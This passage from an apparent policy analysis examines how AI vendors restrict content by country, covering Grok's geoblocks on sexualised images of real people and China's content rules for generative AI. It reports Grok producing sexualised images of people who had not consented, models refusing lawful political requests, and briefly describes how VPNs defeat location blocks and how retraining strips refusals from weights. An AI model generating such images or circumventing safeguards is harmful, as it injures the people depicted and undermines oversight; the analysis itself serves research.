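| Where people used Grok | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Generating new images of real people in revealing clothing |
|---|---|---|
| The Grok account, which replies to posts on X | Blocked for all users | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own section within X | Not covered | Blocked where illegal |
| The separate Grok app and website | Not covered | Not covered |

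The worldwide ban was therefore narrow, because it covered only the account that posts its answers in public.

### Why one rule was general and the other local

X did not explain why it banned edits worldwide but applied the other block only by location. Musk had said that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal", which would naturally lead to blocking by location but doesn't account for a worldwide ban on edits.

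Blocking edits only in some countries may have brought little benefit, because Britain, the EU, India, France, Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia and California had all objected within two weeks. If a vendor has to block a feature in most large markets, it earns little by keeping it on in the rest. An edit also starts from a photograph of a particular person, who can complain. A newly generated picture of a celebrity in swimwear is probably lawful in more countries than such an edit.

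Publicity may have mattered more. The Grok account posted its edits publicly, often where the person in the photograph could see them, and X's only worldwide rule applied to that account. Frankenreiter would classify the rule as mostly voluntary compliance.

xAI also had a commercial reason to restrict as little as possible. It had marketed Grok as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to a lawsuit by Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A block by location let it keep that selling point wherever the law allowed.

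### How a location block works and how it errs

A vendor usually starts by looking up the user's IP address in a database that matches address ranges to countries, then checks the country against a list of places where the feature is off. It can also use the country on the account, which the user chose or the vendor worked out from a phone number or payment card. On a phone, the vendor can use the app store region, since Apple and Google tie each customer's store account to a country.

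A user's IP address, account country and app store region are all unreliable guides to where they are. A VPN (a service that routes traffic through another computer) gives the user an IP address in whichever country they pick. Travellers on a roaming plan often appear to be at home. An account's country goes out of date when its owner moves, and an app store region doesn't help when someone uses the website.

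A vendor can combine these signals, but it has to choose between missing more users in the strict country and wrongly blocking more users elsewhere. Suppose a hypothetical vendor has 10 million users in a country that bans a feature and 90 million elsewhere. IP addresses give the wrong location for 5% of users in the strict country and 1% of the others, and the countries listed on accounts are wrong for 10% and 2%. A block based on IP address alone misses 500,000 people and wrongly stops 900,000. If the vendor blocks anyone whom either signal places in the strict country, and the errors are independent, it misses only 50,000 but wrongly stops about 2.7 million. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who hides their IP address may also have given a false country.

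These averages also understate the problem, because the people most determined to misuse a feature are the most likely to get around the block.

A more basic weakness is that the block depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture is. Someone in a country without a ban can make a picture of a woman who lives in London and post it on X, where people in Britain can see it. To protect her, X would also have to hide the picture there or remove it.

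The vendor also has to decide where the feature is illegal, and X named no countries in its rule. On January 15 the Associated Press used a free account based in California to generate images of people in bikinis. Without seeing X's list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the block failed or X considered such images legal in California.

### Whether the restrictions held

Within a day, the Associated Press and The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures on X with the "Edit image" button. Read literally, X's ban on edits did not cover that button.

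AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10%. The share had already fallen by January 13 and 14, so the rules X announced on the evening of the 14th can't explain most of the drop. The earlier limit to paying users is a more likely cause. The group could still get far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X.

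In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) said Reuters had found that Grok produced sexualised images even when testers told it the people shown had not consented.

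None of these tests made the same request from both a country with a ban and one without, so nobody has published an error rate for X's location block. Ofcom audited Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), but has not yet made any findings on illegal content.

### Whether regulators accept a location block

Ofcom accepts location blocks in principle. When it opened its investigation, Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. It also reported that, as a result of its enforcement, some high-risk sites were no longer available to UK IP addresses.

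Ofcom's head of online safety wrote to a House of Lords committee that services are "no longer in breach" after they geoblock UK users (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths was unhappy that a service can lift its block at any time, but Ofcom can ask a court to cut it off from the UK only while a breach continues. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom apply for such orders in advance.

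X blocks one feature but stays open to British users, so its case is more complicated than that of a site that shuts them all out. The Act concerns what people in Britain see, so X would still have to deal with illegal images that users make abroad and post. Ofcom called X's January measures "a welcome development" but kept investigating, partly because a later fix doesn't excuse an earlier breach.

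In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact, provides search or produces pornography. In mid-January, the UK offence of creating, rather than sharing, such an image was not yet in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). The government then promised to bring it into force immediately, and to make it a crime to supply "nudification" tools, which create fake nude pictures of real people.

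The EU's new ban on such tools is also territorial, since its rules for vendors cover systems placed on the EU market, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. So a company that withdrew the feature from the EU would presumably comply.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has fined X over the images. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a flaw that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The maximum fine Ofcom can impose is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

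The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and has not reached a decision. X has published three annual risk reports under that law and did not assess Grok in any of them. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X's January statements about restricting edits were "false, deceptive or misleading", because people could still make the restricted edits in the separate app and website. A company that announces a partial restriction may therefore be held responsible for how the public understood it.

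Private plaintiffs have also sued, some over images that Grok allegedly made from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. It first sued a user in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*) and has since sued at least two more.

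According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the company said in November that it had built Grok's protections to refuse every request for explicit images of minors or real people. It did not mention location, so it may have replaced its January geoblock with a rule that applies everywhere. But the geoblock covered images of people in bikinis, which the company may not consider explicit, so X may still be blocking those country by country.

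### What each approach costs

Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that most major AI developers built their products to refuse sexualised images, and xAI's own marketing is consistent with that claim.

A vendor that refuses a type of image edit in every country has one rule to write and test, and needs neither location data nor a list of national laws. But it loses customers, such as swimwear shops that want to edit their catalogues and people who want to retouch holiday photos. The lost revenue grows with the vendor's sales.

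Blocking a feature only where the law requires it lets the vendor keep customers in places with lenient laws. Looking up users' locations is fairly cheap, but staff have to keep track of the law in every country, and Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. A country may also impose a broader block than the vendor's own, as Malaysia and Indonesia did when they blocked all of Grok, including the features that were legal there.

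Penalties can determine whether a vendor does better by blocking a feature locally or refusing it everywhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that pictures of real people in revealing clothing earn a vendor $10 million a year, $2 million of it in places that ban them. Refusing everywhere would cost $10 million. A local block would cost $2 million in sales and perhaps $1 million for lawyers, location data and testing, so it would save $7 million. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, and at that rate 2,800 violations would cancel the saving. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made that many images in about 25 minutes, though a court might not count every image as a violation, and most would have had nothing to do with Virginia.

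Small vendors that rent an image model usually get their supplier's refusals with it, so adopting a general rule takes them almost no extra work. Small sites built to undress people in images are harder to regulate. Ofcom has issued 31 fines under the Online Safety Act, totaling more than £7 million, to 11 providers, mostly small services based abroad. Only two have paid, a total of £135,000. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU the day after its ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

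## China's content rules and models released abroad

X could restrict Grok's images country by country because a location block doesn't change the model. China's rules on generative AI also apply to the model itself. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a vendor has to show how the model answers political questions. Many Chinese vendors publish their models' weights for anyone in the world to download.

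### Political limits and pass marks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu summarise them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Vendors must use lawful training data, and screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. Before launch, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots.

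The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a model that a company offers only abroad.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), expresses the political limits as numbers. It took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but vendors have good reason to follow it because it was written partly to support filing. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement.

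| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
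| Questions the model must answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model must answer questions on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a vendor can't pass by training it to refuse everything political.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A vendor therefore can't meet the mark by filtering the output of a model that answers freely, and has to change the training data or the post-training. A model can still pass with one risky answer in ten, and the standard separately requires software that checks what users type.

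Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

### Filing and small vendors

Vendors had filed 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had registered with a local office, a lighter procedure open to products that call an already filed model. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filings grew by two thirds and registered apps more than doubled.

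A full filing seems to be a fixed cost, because the standard's assessment methods call for at least 3,000 test questions, updated monthly, and 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, however many users the service has. A start-up can avoid much of this work by building on a filed model. That probably helps small vendors survive, but it also makes them depend on the companies that can afford to file.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the system favors large firms. The official totals count services, and one company can file several. China gained 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. The rules haven't stopped people from founding companies, but most of these may never offer a service that needs filing.

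Beijing offers companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A two-month wait still matters more to a start-up that is running out of money than to Alibaba. Large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft the standard, but so did younger ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax.

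Enforcement reaches beyond the filed services. By July 2026, a CAC campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services combined. The total doesn't show whether small vendors were affected more than large ones.

### Refusals in the weights and refusals from a filter

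Chinese vendors have applied the rules both in choosing training data and in filtering content. Pan and Xu quote CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that blocks sensitive content. BaiChuan's change affects what its future models learn, but the other two companies can switch off or replace their filters at any time.

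Outside researchers can distinguish refusals by a vendor's filter from refusals by the model itself. A filter often returns an error message instead of an answer. Running the downloaded weights on another computer removes the vendor's filter, so any refusal that remains comes from the model. Some models also show their reasoning, which can contain facts that the final answer leaves out.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used DeepSeek's own API to ask its R1 model to comment on 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. Some requests returned only the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. Other replies left out sensitive points that had appeared in the model's reasoning, which suggests that the omissions came from training.

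*R1dacted* (2025) tested R1's weights outside DeepSeek's own service. It collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and other models did not, so a large set of refusals is built into the weights. QwQ-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of the same prompts, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. However, the test would miss any topic that QwQ avoids and R1 doesn't, and the count of clear refusals leaves out evasive answers.

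DeepSeek's refusals have also spread to DeepSeek-R1-70B, which the company made by training an American model, Meta's Llama, on answers from R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused to discuss subjects such as censorship and China's political system, which Llama itself would discuss. In a sample of 300 responses, the model cut its reasoning short in 96% of the refusals.

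### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics through APIs, in most cases 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai in one version and Washington and Atlanta in another.

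| Model | Questions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 145 on Chinese politics, in Chinese | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | Same | 36% |
| Ernie Bot, from Baidu (2023) | Same | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | Same | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | Same | 0% to 2.8% |
| DeepSeek (2026) | 72 requests set in China, then the same 72 set abroad | 90.3%, then 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (2026) | Same | 70.8%, then 12.5% |
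| QwQ-32B, weights only (2025) | 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored | 0.1% |

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that the refusals are political and not just general caution, because the wording barely changed. The Chinese models also refused to help organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found officials more worried about collective action than criticism.

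The very large gap between the figures for Qwen3.8 Max and QwQ-32B doesn't prove that Alibaba relies mainly on a filter, because the models and the questions were different. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the vendor's platform as refusals, so their figure combines the effects of the filter and the weights. None of these studies put the same questions to a model's service in China, a copy hosted abroad and the bare weights, which would be the clearest way to measure the effect of each layer.

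Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese-language training data could explain their results. The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the 2023 measures took effect. This could be an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain its low rate.

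Most users would rarely notice the effects of China's content rules. In tests on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). The refusals were concentrated on subjects sensitive in China.

### Why open weights matter

A filter affects only the service that runs it. A Berlin start-up that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers avoids the vendor's filter but still gets the refusals trained into the model. Liu and colleagues point out that such restrictions carry over to every copy, fine-tuned version and product built on the model. Others have retrained some of these models to remove the refusals, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025.

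A small vendor that builds on a Chinese model may not know that it has inherited the model's content restrictions. Pan and Xu cite GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that drew concerns about censorship because it was built on Qwen. Even apparently harmless questions can trigger a refusal. DeepSeek did not give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

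Wrong answers are harder to catch than refusals. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Some of these errors may be ordinary hallucinations, but a start-up that tested its product only for refusals would miss them.

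The Chinese standard makes it more likely that models released abroad will carry China's political rules, because it tests raw output. If regulators tested only the finished service, a vendor could keep those rules in a filter and publish a model without them.

### Foreign products in China

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no official service in mainland China. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but American vendors also restrict access themselves. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control in September 2025. These decisions had more to do with security and competition than with Chinese content rules, so the absence of American models is not clear evidence that strict laws drive vendors out of a market.

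Companies that sell devices or software in China can use a local model instead of a foreign one. In an earlier version of the safety requirements, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 told vendors building on another company's foundation model to choose one that had been filed with regulators.

Apple has done this with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers. Regulators approved it in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The licence record for one new iPhone lists Apple's own filing and two Alibaba models (China Daily, 2026, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*). Testing began on November 4, and an iPhone launch is planned for December (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*). The planned launch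 is more than two years after the American one, and the new version of Siri is still missing.

Using a partner's model is an extreme form of early fork, because the two versions share no training. But it costs Apple far less than training a second model, since Alibaba has already paid for the training and the filing. Such partnerships can also help small Chinese vendors. Merits & Tree report that several of Samsung's flagship phones will carry a model from ModelBest, a Beijing start-up.

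### Whether this is a California effect

Frankenreiter's test for a cost-based California effect is whether separate versions would cost more than a single one, and it applies to repressive rules as well as protective ones. DeepSeek follows China's content rules more widely than the law requires, since its model refuses some questions from people outside China, where the 2023 measures don't apply.

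The cost explanation is plausible, because foreign customers seldom ask about the forbidden subjects. Suppose a hypothetical vendor earns $50 million a year abroad and the refusals drive away 0.2% of that, or $100,000. If a second version, post-trained without the refusals, costs $500,000 a year to maintain and test, the vendor would rather keep the refusals in the model it releases abroad. Perplexity's retraining shows that an outsider can make such a version, so the expense can't be prohibitive, but even a modest expense can exceed the benefit.

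Fear of the government could produce the same behavior. A Chinese company might not dare to publish a model that talks freely about Tiananmen, even if that version cost nothing to make and the 2023 measures didn't forbid it. Pan and Xu also warn that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. QwQ-32B is a counterexample, because its weights contained few of R1's refusals even though Alibaba works under the same law. DeepSeek's exported refusals are therefore a California effect in the loose sense. They may also be one in the cost-based sense, but nobody has compared the costs.

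American vendors' models sometimes behave as if foreign censorship applied to their users, though the vendors haven't knowingly adopted China's rules worldwide. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked for political material such as critical flyers and poems about different governments. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers made identical requests about five places with restrictive speech laws, including China and Thailand, and five relatively permissive ones, including Japan and Chile. They ran the tests from Australia, but some models acted as though the restrictive countries' laws applied there.

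This probably happens because the models learned from their training data that such criticism is illegal or dangerous in those countries, and because they are cautious in general. The cost of maintaining separate versions can't explain it, since a model could ignore Thai law for an Australian user without a second version. In the CROSSLEX test, models similarly recalled each jurisdiction's law but mixed up which one applied.
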